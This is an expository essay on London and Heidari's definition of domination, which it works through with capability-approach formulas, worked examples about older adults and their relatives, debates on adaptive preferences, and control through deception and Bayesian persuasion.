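# Domination: When One Agent Shapes Another Person's Choices to Serve Its Own Goals

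## What domination means here, and the model it is stated in

Domination is a relationship in which an agent has so much power over a person's choices that the person does what the agent wants, whether or not it fits the person's own idea of a good life. It is a topic in moral and political philosophy. The best-known examples are extreme, such as slavery and tyranny, but it can also exist in an ordinary household.

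A man of eighty-one lives alone in a village and no longer drives. His son drives him, opens his post and looks after his bank account. The son wants him at home on Thursdays, so he stays at home and misses the chess club. The son wants him to give up his allotment, and he does. Then the son decides that he should see more of his grandchildren, and he does so gladly, because he loves them. Someone who wanted to predict what the father will do next month would learn more by asking the son than by asking the father.

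### The definition, clause by clause

In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari define domination within a larger account of how people can help or wrong one another through AI systems. They write *i* for the person whose choices are at stake and *j* for the dominating agent. "Agent" in their paper means a human being, so *j* may use an AI system but is never one itself.

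They define domination roughly as a relationship in which *j* has enough power over *i*'s choices that *i* will live or act in whatever way *j* wants, whether or not that fits *i*'s own values. This power can be over what *i* knows, the circumstances in which *i* chooses, or something else that could sway the choice.

The first clause concerns power, and an "or" joins its parts, so control over any one of them is enough. The son in the example may control information (he opens the post, and his father never sees the chess club's offer of a lift) or circumstances (he has the only car). The last part is open-ended and includes emotion, habit and the way someone presents the options. "Choice modulators" is a convenient name for everything on the list. The clause sets no fixed amount of power. How much is enough depends on the result, and therefore on the person. The son's car gives him a great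 deal of power over his father but none over a neighbour who drives.

The second clause is the conditional that when *j* wants it, *i* does it. It describes a pattern in which *i*'s conduct follows *j*'s wishes. One instance of *i* doing what *j* wanted is weak evidence for that pattern, since people often do what others want for their own reasons. Better evidence is what *i* would have done if *j* had wanted something different. In the example of the father and son, the question is whether the father would have gone out on Thursdays if his son had wanted him out of the house.

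Taken literally, the conditional could be true of a son who never wants anything. London and Heidari do not address that case directly, but they write that the dominating agent uses its powers to shape the person's conduct, and that the person acts as they do because the option is best by that agent's standards. On balance, their account seems to be about power that is used at least some of the time, rather than power that an agent has but never uses.

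The third clause is that *i* complies regardless of *i*'s values, which need not mean against them. The father's visits to his grandchildren suit him very well, but he would have made them even if they had not. A person can therefore be dominated even when the act serves their values. An act that damages their values may be their own mistake and not a result of domination. "Values" here means the person's informed and considered values, which can differ from what the person wants at the moment.

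London and Heidari's example of domination is looser than their definition. In it, someone who controls what a social media platform shows its users spreads misinformation during a political campaign, and so moves the users' sentiments towards some movement or ideology. The example shows that the motive need not be money, and London and Heidari are concerned less with who profits than with whether the influence is legitimate. But a small shift in a user's sympathies doesn't mean the user will do what the campaigner wants whenever the campaigner wants it. Whether the case meets the definition depends on how reliably the users comply, which the example doesn't specify.

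### The capability model

To apply the definition, we need to know what *i* could have done and how good each possibility was by *i*'s own standards. London and Heidari base their representation of both on the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. This approach assesses people's situations by what they are actually able to do and be, and treats resources such as income as a means of gaining those abilities.

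Their running example is an older adult who reads library books of her own choosing. Reading them takes more than books. It depends on:

- **resources**, written *x*, such as the bus fare to the library. The set of all the resource bundles that *i* commands is *X*;
- **personal characteristics**, written *c*, such as the physical ability to make the trip and the acquired skill of reading, which itself includes knowing a language and its alphabet;
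- **social conditions**, written *s*, such as whether there is a library within reach and whether a social norm keeps people like her out of it;
- **a pattern of use**, written *f*, which is what she does with all this: she travels to the library, borrows a book and reads it. The set of patterns open to her is *F*.

The model's output is a set of **functionings**, the things a person does and is, such as reading, being healthy or living with family. The symbol *b* stands for a combination of functionings, in effect one way of living. The model treats *b* as the result of applying a pattern of use, *f*, to the inputs: *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

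London and Heidari add social conditions to Sen's version because the same person with the same money can do very different things in different places. A villager who reads well may still have no practical way of getting a book if all the libraries are in large towns, the roads are poor and no buses serve the countryside.

At the moment of choice, *i* can pick a resource bundle and a pattern of use but has to take *c* and *s* as given. Both can change over time. An adult who practises reading acquires a skill, and age can take abilities away; a person can campaign to reform a society or move to another one. London and Heidari use "interaction" to mean anything another agent or an AI system does that alters *i*'s resources, characteristics or social conditions.

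The **option set** *Q* gathers everything *i* could achieve:

$$Q_i = \{\, b \in B_i : b = f(x; s_i, c_i) \text{ for some } f \in F \text{ and some } x \in X_i \,\}$$

A way of living is in *Q* if *i* can reach it by putting some bundle of available resources to some available use, given *i*'s characteristics and society. *B* is the wider space of ways of living that are relevant to some plausible life plan.

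*Q* contains no information about what is worth choosing. For that the model has a valuation *v*, which represents *i*'s conception of the good: the goals and values *i* holds on informed reflection. It assigns each way of living a list of scores, one for each of *i*'s goals. If someone cared about career and family alone, *v* would give two numbers per option. One option outranks another when it is better on at least one goal and no worse on any of the rest. The **best available lives**, *M*, are those that nothing else in *Q* outranks:

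$$M(Q_i, v_i) = \{\, b \in Q_i : \text{there is no } b' \in Q_i \text{ with } v_i(b') \succ v_i(b) \,\}$$

The sign ≻ means "outranks". As an example with invented scores, suppose the father in the village has two goals, reading and closeness to his family, and four options.

| Way of living | Reading | Family | In *M*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library every week, family on Sundays | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Moving in with his son, far from any library | 1 | 5 | Yes |
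| Library once a month, family on Sundays | 3 | 2 | No: the first option outranks it |
| No library, family at Christmas | 1 | 1 | No: every other option outranks it |

Two lives remain, and London and Heidari deliberately leave them unranked because they hold that choosing among the lives in *M* is the person's own prerogative. They replace Sen's *v*, a single number, with a list, partly to accommodate people who think their values do not reduce to one number and Kantians who object on principle to valuing persons on the same scale as things. A person who does rank everything on one scale still fits the model as a special case.

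This choice affects which losses the model can detect. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) instead defines a capability as a move from one state of the world to another, and values a person's capabilities by the best state within reach: *V*(*i*, *w*) = max *v*(*i*, *f*(*w*)). If we score each option in the table by adding up its row, the top two options tie at 6. If somebody then puts the library out of the father's reach, the maximum is still 6 and he appears to have lost nothing. In London and Heidari's model, *M* shrinks from two lives to one, because he has lost the life built around reading. Their model is better for judging domination, since a dominating agent often doesn't need to make a person's best option worse and can simply close off the rival to the option that the agent prefers.

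*M* alone does not determine whether a relationship counts as domination, though. Suppose the son wants his father to move in, the father does, and this is one of the best lives available to the father. The relationship still fits the definition if the father would have moved in whatever he valued, because his son wanted it.

The formulas do not capture all of the definition. *Q* and *M* represent what is available and what it is worth to *i* before *i* chooses, and London and Heidari say explicitly that their criteria do not apply after the choice. Domination, however, concerns how the choice comes about. London and Heidari define benefit and assistance formally, but they describe domination in prose with the help of the symbols. The model also has no symbol for what *i* believes about the options, even though information comes first in their list of what *j* may control. The model can therefore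 supply a standard to compare a person's conduct with, but whoever judges the conduct has to find out by other means what produced it.

The model also covers only adults who are competent to make their own decisions. It describes their situation at the time of an interaction, not over a whole life, and it treats *v* as fixed. This last assumption fits long relationships poorly, because a dominating agent may change what the person values over time.

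### Assistance, the opposite of domination

London and Heidari call domination the antithesis of assistance, and the contrast explains much of what they think is wrong with domination. They use "assistance" to mean more than adding an option. A voice-controlled speaker, for example, lets its owner play music without reaching for a phone. This enlarges *Q* but leaves *M* unchanged for most owners, so they count it as a benefit only in a weak sense. London made the same point to Carnegie Mellon University, where he and Heidari work, when he asked how many people had bought an Alexa and no longer used it.

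A meaningful benefit can take two forms. One is an improvement in the basic capabilities that anyone needs to form and pursue a plan of life, such as health or control over one's surroundings. London and Heidari's examples include AI systems that locate victims in collapsed buildings or plan routes for relief supplies. The other is an improvement by the person's own values. Formally, for every life in *M* before the interaction, *Q* after it must contain one at least as good by *i*'s values, and for at least one of those earlier lives, *Q* must contain a strictly better one. Their example is a person in the early stages of cognitive decline who struggles to plan and shop for meals. A system that helps with the menu, the budget and the steps of cooking may preserve something the person loves, or the independence that other things they love depend on.

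London and Heidari explain that in a relationship of assistance, the helper and the person being helped pursue the same goal because the helper cares about the other person. That person's success in living by their own values therefore matters to the helper too. If the father wants to go to the library to read, a son who is assisting him wants him to get there because that is what his father wants.

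Assistance can look just like domination from the outside, because in both cases *j* wants *i* to do something and *i* does it. They differ in which of the two adapts to the other. In assistance, *j*'s wish depends on *i*'s values, so if the father lost interest in books and took up fishing, the son would start driving him to the river. In domination, *i*'s conduct depends on *j*'s wish, and the Thursdays would stay the same even if the father's interests changed. London and Heidari describe assistance as a relationship of deep respect for a person as the subject of their own life, and write that in domination *j* reduces the person to an instrument.

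"Antithesis" here does not mean that every relationship is one or the other. A baker who has no interest in how his customers live, and whose customers can buy their bread elsewhere, neither dominates them nor shares their goals. The two can also occur together, at least under the formal test, which measures effects, not motives. The son's car puts the library within his father's reach, but it also makes the father dependent on him, and London and Heidari warn that relying on a system for things that matter greatly to people makes them vulnerable. Proof that *j* has improved *i*'s options therefore does not rule out that *j* dominates *i*.

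### The older political idea

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025), the word comes from the Latin *dominus*, a master, and philosophers often treat the relation of slaver to enslaved as the most obvious case. The modern debate owes most to the neorepublicans, among them Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett, for whom domination is roughly an unchecked power to interfere in someone's choices, whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, a slave is dominated even if his owner is kind or lazy and leaves him alone. Maas's *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, applies this conception to digital technology and defines domination as living under an agent's uncontrolled power. London and Heidari's definition differs in two ways. It has no condition about checks on the power, and it depends on what the person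 actually does when the other party wants something. A kind owner who never wants anything of his slave is therefore a doubtful case of domination under their definition, though a clear one for the neorepublicans. The closest relative in the older literature may be a view that the encyclopedia attributes to Christopher McCammon, for whom dominating power is power that warrants confidence that one agent's will can simply replace another's. McCammon builds on Scott Anderson's account of coercion as power suited to stopping a person from pursuing her aims whatever her reasons, which is close to London and Heidari's "regardless". The neorepublican view is the better guide to which powers a society should allow anyone to hold, but London and Heidari's is more direct for deciding whether a particular person's choices are now serving someone else's goals.

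### Publication and reception

London and Heidari released their paper as a preprint in 2023, and the journal *Minds and Machines* published it in 2024. They also presented the work as *A Capability Approach to Modeling AI Beneficence*, with domination among the keywords, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2023. They told Carnegie Mellon University that they hoped to turn the framework into teaching material for AI designers and developers, and they planned to run workshops and apply it to ongoing AI projects. Ratti and Graves cite the paper in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), but they aim to ground AI ethics as a discipline in the capability approach, and they use the auditing of medical AI tools as their illustration. The definition of domination seems to have drawn no published reply so far, so readers have to work out its difficulties from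 the text and from related debates on manipulation, coercion, exploitation and paternalism.

### The questions for a judge

Deciding whether a relationship, practice or system involves domination in this sense requires answering the questions below. They start with the values and options of the person who may be dominated, because these are what we compare that person's conduct with.

1. What does the person value on informed reflection, and what could they have chosen?
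2. Does another agent have power over the person's information, over their circumstances, or over the emotions, habits and presentation that affect their choices?
3. Is that power strong enough that the person does what the agent wants whatever the person values, or does it only make some choices more likely?
4. Whose goals do the choices serve, and is material gain for somebody else among them, as in exploitation?
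5. Is the agent acting for what they take to be the person's own good, and is the influence of a kind that people may legitimately have over one another?
6. How much does the person lose, and what would have to change for the relationship to stop being one of domination?

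## Establishing what the person values and what they could have chosen

To tell whether someone acts regardless of their own values, a judge has to establish what those values are and which options the person had before considering anyone's power. Values and options are both hard to observe, and the dominating agent may have influenced both.

### Considered values and passing preferences

London and Heidari distinguish a person's considered values, *v*, from every other preference the person might act on, which they write *u* and we can call passing preferences. People rarely consult *v* directly. They mostly choose by preferences they have built up over the years, which largely agree with *v*. Passing preferences differ from *v* when, for instance, a strong desire leads someone to pick an option without considering how it will affect their other plans. This is harmless when someone is choosing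 between two kinds of pencil to sign a form, but London and Heidari regard it as a breakdown in the person's agency when the choice is momentous.

One of their examples is a man who knows that when he is drunk, he is likely to send messages he will later regret. Before he goes out, he installs software that blocks them unless he solves some simple maths problems. Once drunk, he will think it best to send the message, but he decided while sober which of the two preferences he wants to live by. His decision is unusually good evidence about *v*, because he made it himself and in advance.

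The word "passing" can mislead, because *u* covers any preference that differs from *v*, however long it lasts. Even a forty-year habit may conflict with what a person values on reflection.

A judge who used *u* as the standard would be easy to fool. Suppose a fraudster phones an older man, pretends that his grandson is in trouble and tells him to buy gift cards. The man now badly wants to buy them, so by the standard of *u* the fraudster has helped him. But anyone who wants to overrule a person can also abuse the distinction, by dismissing her objections as a passing mood. Evidence that a preference is only passing should therefore come from the person herself as far as possible, not from the party whose influence is in question. London and Heidari warn that people are likely to misjudge how well they know someone else's values.

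### Rosa's five options

Rosa, a 78-year-old widow, is deciding where to live. She cares about running her own life and being close to her family. The table lists five arrangements, with invented scores out of ten.

| Option | Living arrangement | Independence | Closeness to family | In *M*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Her own house, an hour from her daughter | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| B | A flat in her daughter's street | 6 | 7 | Yes |
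| C | Sheltered housing across town from her daughter | 5 | 6 | No |
| D | A room in her daughter's house | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| E | A rented cottage on the coast | 8 | 2 | No |

B outranks C because it scores higher on both independence (6 against 5) and closeness (7 against 6). A also outranks E on both independence (9 against 8) and closeness (3 against 2). Nothing outranks A or D, because no other option gives her as much independence as A or brings her as close to her family as D. Nothing outranks B either, because only D beats it on closeness, and D is worse on independence. The best available lives, *M*, are therefore A, B and D.

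Adding up the scores would be simpler, but the winner would depend on how much each goal counts. If both count equally, B wins with 13 against 12 for A and D. If independence gets a share *w* of the weight and family gets the rest, A totals 3 + 6*w*, B totals 7 − *w* and D totals 9 − 6*w*. D comes first when *w* is below 2/5, B when it is between 2/5 and 4/7, and A when it is above 4/7. Whoever sets the weights has in effect chosen where Rosa will live, and London and Heidari hold that this choice belongs to her. C and E can't come first on any weighting, because C totals one less than B and E one less than A.

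Adding the scores also assumes that a point of independence is worth the same as a point of closeness. If we doubled the family scores, D would have the highest total, 21, although nothing about Rosa's life would have changed. To work out *M*, a judge only needs to know how Rosa ranks the options on each goal, which is much easier to find out.

The goals have to be ends, not means. In London and Heidari's example, one person values camping and fishing as part of a good life, while another values them only as one way of being in touch with nature. The second person loses little if the river closes and the woods stay open. If Rosa wants to keep her car, we should ask whether she loves driving or uses it to get to her friends.

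We also need to check that the list of options contains what Rosa could really have had, given her money, her health and the housing where she lives, even if she didn't know about all of it. The list also needs a start date. If her daughter talked a landlord out of renting Rosa the flat last spring, a list that starts in the summer will leave out B, and C will appear to be one of her best available lives. London and Heidari acknowledge that the choice of time span matters ethically but leave it for others to discuss. For a relationship that has lasted years, it seems best to start before the influence in question began.

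If Rosa ends up in C while B is available, that needs an explanation. She may not know about B, she may be acting on a passing preference, or somebody else may want her in C. The table may also omit one of her goals, such as having a garden. The judge should rule out that omission first, because it would be the judge's own mistake and easy to correct.

### Finding out what someone values

We can start with what Rosa has done before. If she turned down a room at her daughter's five years ago and spent her savings on a stairlift, independence probably matters to her. But past choices only show how she ranked the options she had at the time. An observer can mistake making the best of a bad situation for what someone wants overall. The philosopher Serene Khader discusses this and related errors in a book for people who work with poor women in the global South, and calls this one "psychologizing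 the structural," according to a review of the book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. She also describes a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband, because she depends on him for income and physical safety. Someone who looked only at her choice might conclude that she doesn't care much about her health. Keeping the goals separate helps to avoid this error, because a person can be doing badly on a goal that matters a great deal to her.

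Rosa can also say what she wants, including about options she has never had. But people judge their situation by what they have learned to expect. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) discusses figures that Amartya Sen used about widows and widowers in India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5% of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", against 48.5% of the widowers, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition. These reports were about health, not values, but they suggest that a judge will learn little from asking Rosa whether she is content. It is better to ask her to choose between specific arrangements while her daughter is out of the room.

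A third method is to give her time to reflect away from pressure, with information from someone who has no stake in the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes education programmes on female genital cutting that the philosopher Diana Meyers recommends for this. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another invited them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but lived in a different culture. Such exercises are never quite neutral, because whoever arranges for Rosa to reflect will influence where her reflection leads. Martha Nussbaum discusses videos that SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, made to show women more of their options. Nussbaum, as quoted by Begon, says nobody would call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day. People approve of the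 videos because they already think that self-respect and earning a living are good.

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman argues that what people say and choose under coercion is less likely to reflect what they really care about, but still can. So a judge can give less weight to what Rosa says at her daughter's table without ignoring it.

The methods sometimes give conflicting results. If Rosa chose and praised independence for decades, then changed her mind within months of her daughter taking over her bank account, the judge has to work out whether her new values are her own.

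### When the other party formed the values

Suppose the daughter wants Rosa in the house to look after the children. For two years she tells Rosa that it is selfish to want her own place at her age, and she turns cold whenever Rosa mentions it. Eventually Rosa agrees, and independence is no longer one of her goals. Only the family column now counts, and D has the highest score in it, a 9. *M* has shrunk from three lives to one, even though all five homes are still available. Rosa moves in gladly. A judge who goes by Rosa's present values will find that she has the best life open to her.

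London and Heidari hold *v* fixed, so their formulas can't measure this loss. For changes in *v*, they refer readers to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who has written about how to make choices when your values will change.

The extreme case is the contented slave, whose owner has trained him from childhood to believe that a good life consists of serving his master. Every order he obeys then fits his values. A less extreme example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She buys the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job, hardly forms any interests of her own, and is quite happy about it. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, and Andrea Westlund points out that the Deferential Wife seems to identify with her preferences in this way.

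Such a wife makes the word "regardless" hard to apply. Because she values deferring to her husband, anything he wants becomes best by her own standards as soon as he wants it. We can instead set deference aside and look at what else she cares about, such as her friends or the city she would rather live in. If none of these affect what she does, she follows his wishes regardless of her other values. This still doesn't prove that he dominates her, because the definition requires that he has power over her choices, and she may have learned to defer long before she met him. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) argues that women sometimes become complicit in their own subordination without anyone having imposed it on them. Some theorists would say that an ideology dominates people like her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a worker who accepts any meaningless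 job because his self-worth depends on not being a "slacker". London and Heidari's definition, though, requires a human agent whose wishes the person follows.

### Sour grapes, and Khader's warning

Philosophers usually discuss these problems as adaptive preferences, a term from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016). In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster asks why justice should be judged by how well people's wants are satisfied if people adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he won't get any, yet a utilitarian would conclude that he loses nothing by being kept from them. For Elster, this adjustment is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A fox who deliberately cultivated a taste for fruit on lower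 branches would not have an adaptive preference in his sense.

An agent who closes off an option may not need to persuade anybody to stop wanting it. For example, if Rosa's daughter quietly lets the old house fall into disrepair, Rosa may come to feel that she never liked it much.

Khader warns against finding this pattern everywhere. She defines adaptive preferences as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions unfavourable to it, and that we believe they might give up after scrutinising them and experiencing better conditions. This definition doesn't imply that people who hold such preferences are irrational. She argues that deprived people fail to want what is good for them in some respects but not all, and that outsiders often mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation. Begon also cites Khader's point that a widow in Sen's figures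 who puts her children's food before her own may care more about them than about herself, or may expect that well-fed children will be able to look after her later.

The warning is especially relevant to domination because a judge who sets aside what Rosa says she wants has to put something in its place, and so risks becoming another person who decides for her.

Khader's reviewer objects that if a preference is a rational response to bad conditions, there is nothing wrong with the preference, only with the choice that the conditions produce. We can often find out whether the preference has changed or only the choice. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. If he prefers a relationship with a woman only because he would otherwise have to leave the community,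 he has weighed a relationship with a woman inside the community against one with a man outside it, and his preference is not adaptive. It is adaptive if he would still prefer the woman when he could stay either way. Similarly, we can ask Rosa whether she would go home if the house were repaired and her daughter didn't mind. If she would, her values are intact and the problem lies in her circumstances.

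### Judging a value by how it was formed

If she says that she wouldn't go home, the judge has to decide whether to accept her new values as the standard. One approach is to look at where those values came from. Pettigrew discusses a proposal by David Enoch, who holds that a preference is not autonomous if it was shaped by unjust conditions, meaning conditions that violate the person's own rights. Enoch's main example is a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and children can eat more than they need, in a society that heavily penalizes women for doing otherwise. She sincerely values the sacrifice. He contrasts her with a teenager who comes to prefer philosophy to music after discovering that she is good at philosophy and not at music. The teenager has also adapted her preferences to her circumstances, but nobody has wronged her.

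Pettigrew replies that a bad origin doesn't always discredit a value. He imagines a gay man who prizes self-sufficiency but can't overcome his society's homophobia alone. The man grudgingly joins a group of activists, and their collective work comes to give his life some of its meaning. Oppression produced this preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to deny that it is autonomous. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues more generally that if adaptive preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive.

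Pettigrew also thinks Enoch's proposal may be circular. A society might offer women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and both might come to want what they get. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's account, whether they are adaptive in that way depends on whether the society is oppressive.

Someone judging whether Rosa was dominated could reason in the same circle, rejecting her values because her daughter dominated her and then finding domination because the values were not her own. They can avoid this by first describing what the daughter did (the reproaches, the coldness, her reasons for both) without calling it domination. Even then, the origin of Rosa's values alone may not settle whether they are her own, because ten years later she may love the life her daughter pushed her into as deeply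 as the activist loves his work.

### Judging it by whether the person would endorse its history

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, leaves more to the person. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. they did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it;
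2. this lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman later reworded the idea in terms of whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how it came about.

This improves on Frankfurt's account, under which a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the person's wholehearted identification with it. It is also practical because a judge can tell Rosa what her daughter was doing and why, and see how she reacts. If she is angry and starts to talk about her house again, her new values were never secure.

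Her approval would be harder to interpret. Paul Benson describes a successful student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. He objects to Christman that she would probably not have resisted this idea even if she had watched it take hold, because it is so deeply ingrained. Pettigrew, following Enoch, adds that a preference a person endorses at every level may be a sign of very deep oppression. Christman himself notes that brainwashers could condition someone so severely that their whole life coherently follows the brainwashers' directions, and that severe enough conditioning could persist even after the person discovered its source. His second condition is meant to exclude such cases, but a judge applying it needs another way to tell which influences inhibit reflection. Mele also points out that the rationality requirement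 covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require rationality in the present as well.

### Judging it by what people have reason to value

Nussbaum thinks the content of a preference matters more than its history. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) she describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband beat her, and who saw the abuse as painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum argues against Elster that unconscious adaptation is often good, as when an adult stops longing to be the best opera singer in the world. She thinks a change of preference is a problem only if it leads someone to prefer what they should not. Her standard is a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and bodily integrity. When a society decides what to guarantee, she would count a habitual preference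 for having one of these capabilities, but not a habitual preference for going without it.

This would deal with the contented slave and with Vasanti, but the list is disputed. Elizabeth Barnes objects that using it would mean treating many physically disabled people's preferences as unreliable just because they are happy with lives that lack something on it. Begon thinks capability theorists can usually avoid this result, but that Nussbaum's method risks a vicious circle. The list is supposed to come from a consensus among people with reliable preferences, but preferences are reliable only if they favour what is on the list. Begon suggests that a preference can be a poor guide to what a person is entitled to and still a good guide to their interests. We can then say that Vasanti is entitled to safety without calling her irrational.

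The approach has a more basic weakness for judging domination, because an agent can serve its own ends by instilling worthwhile values. Closeness to one's family is worth valuing, so what Rosa has come to want would meet Nussbaum's standard. Pettigrew makes a related point about Virginia Woolf's Angel in the House, who always takes the worst piece of chicken and sits in the draught. If a man in a fairly equal society had reached the same preferences through reflection, we might find them strange but almost admirable.

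### Ordinary upbringing

One objection to all of this is that nobody chooses their first values. Christman himself starts from the fact that nobody is self-made. Parents, teachers and friends shape what we care about, and many feminist philosophers argue that people need such relationships to become autonomous. If another person's influence were enough to disqualify a value, nobody would have a conception of the good that a dominating agent could disregard.

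Upbringing can still go badly wrong, as in Susan Wolf's example of JoJo. His father, a sadistic tyrant, raises him to share his outlook, and JoJo embraces it completely. Wolf concludes that JoJo is not free, because his childhood has damaged his ability to tell right from wrong. But that explanation doesn't cover a child whose parents raise her to be harmless, kind and always at their disposal.

London and Heidari's definition suggests a different place to draw the line. Parents who taught their daughter to love music can't make her prefer football at forty by changing their minds, because her love of music no longer depends on what they want. If Rosa's values would change again once her daughter got tired of the arrangement and began to praise independence, then they still depend on her daughter's wishes and can't serve as the standard for judging the relationship. This test won't settle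 every case. The owner who trained a slave from childhood may never want anything different, so we may never see whether the slave's values would change with the owner's wishes.

When doubt remains, the judge can assess the choice by both sets of values. Rosa's best available lives were A, B and D by her old values, and only D by her new ones. D is on both lists, so the move is defensible either way, and a case against the daughter would have to rest on how she brought the move about.

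## Control through information

Rosa chooses among the homes she thinks she can have, based on what she thinks living in them would be like. Her daughter can therefore change where Rosa lives just by changing what Rosa believes about the homes.

### Three ways to deceive

London and Heidari describe deception as shaping the information available to a person so that they choose what the deceiver prefers, instead of what they would have preferred themselves. The deceiver can do this in three ways:

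- **hiding an option**, so that the person doesn't know it is available;
- **misstating the person's means or abilities**, so that they think they can't take the option;
- **misstating what the option is worth**, so that another one seems to outrank it.

Suppose this time Rosa's daughter wants Rosa to move to option C, the sheltered housing across town, because she would rather not have her mother living so close. The scores below again rate independence and closeness to family.

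| Option | True scores | What the daughter does | What Rosa believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: her own house | 9, 3 | Says Rosa's savings won't pay for a new roof | She can't afford it |
| B: a flat in her daughter's street | 6, 7 | Throws away the landlord's letter | She doesn't know about it |
| C: sheltered housing | 5, 6 | Describes it accurately | 5, 6 |
| D: a room in her daughter's house | 3, 9 | Says the family will be out most evenings | 3, 5 |
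| E: a cottage on the coast | 8, 2 | Says Rosa's savings won't pay the rent | She can't afford it |

As far as Rosa can tell, she can only have C or D, and C serves both of her goals better, so she moves into C. Her values haven't changed and her reasoning is sound, but she has ended up in a home that ranks below B.

The daughter needed all of these deceptions. If she had only hidden the flat, A, C and D would all have looked like the best available lives, and Rosa might have picked A or D instead of C. If she had then lied about the roof but not the rent, the cottage would also have looked like one of the best, because only A outranks it. Getting someone to make one particular choice means dealing with every attractive alternative, which is hard to do with a single lie.

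It is much easier for someone who opens Rosa's post and looks after her bank account. In that position, the daughter could also have steered Rosa into D by describing D accurately and disparaging C. This is power over Rosa, rather than just one successful lie, because the daughter can choose which option Rosa ends up with.

In London and Heidari's description of deception, the hidden option is still available, but the person is unaware of it. Describing Rosa's case this way keeps the flat among her options and shows what she lost. London and Heidari also treat information as one of a person's resources, so we could instead say that throwing away the letter removed the flat from her option set, but this description is less useful.

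Their own example is an older woman who uses a home monitoring system because someone has hidden how much it records. They add that makers of AI systems can obscure how a product gathers and processes information, so that people don't leave for another solution.

### Choosing which true facts to show

The daughter might control Rosa's choice without lying. She could truthfully tell Rosa about two burglaries in her road, the price of a new roof and a friend who fell on the stairs, and never mention the problems at the sheltered housing.

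London and Heidari are not entirely clear about whether selecting information in this way is deception. When they discuss paternalism, they write that filtering the information available to someone to control their choice is deception. When they discuss exploitation, they describe outright deception as communicating something false or misleading. The two statements agree if the selection misleads, as it would if Rosa took her daughter's list for a fair summary. It is harder to call the selection deception if the person knows that someone with a stake in the outcome decided which facts to look for, and she sees everything they found. That case matters because the selection can still have a large effect.

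### The prosecutor and the judge

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether one person can change what another does by controlling her information, even if she is perfectly rational and knows what he is trying to do. "Bayesian" means that she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

In their main example, a prosecutor faces a judge in a court where 30% of defendants are guilty, and both know this. The judge cares only about reaching the right verdict and thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, and by assumption does what the prosecutor wants.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and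 what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

In a hypothetical example, a judge tries 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty. Without an investigation, she acquits them all, because each is probably innocent. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants.

The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of every seven innocent ones. It therefore incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she knows that half of these 60 people are innocent. But she convicts them all because a 50% chance of guilt is enough for her. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

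The prosecutor can't do any better, because a rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to what she believed before. Here they do:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$$

Now let *r* be the share of defendants she convicts. She must think each of them at least 50% likely to be guilty, and she can't think anyone less than 0% likely, so the average is at least 0.5*r*. As the average has to be 0.3,

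$$0.5\,r \le 0.3, \quad \text{so} \quad r \le 0.6.$$

To convict all 100, she would have to think that each of them is at least 50% likely to be guilty while knowing that only 30 are.

The maximum share of defendants the prosecutor can get convicted depends on how much evidence the judge demands. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the maximum would be 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 33 in 100, only slightly more than the 30 who would be convicted if the investigation revealed the truth.

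It also depends on her understanding the investigation. If she wrongly believed that its results were always right, the prosecutor could design one that incriminated everybody, and she would convict all 100. So selecting evidence is far more powerful when the person doesn't know how the selection works. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when a rational judge does understand, the prosecutor couldn't gain more from any other way of communicating, including ones that let him lie or keep quiet.

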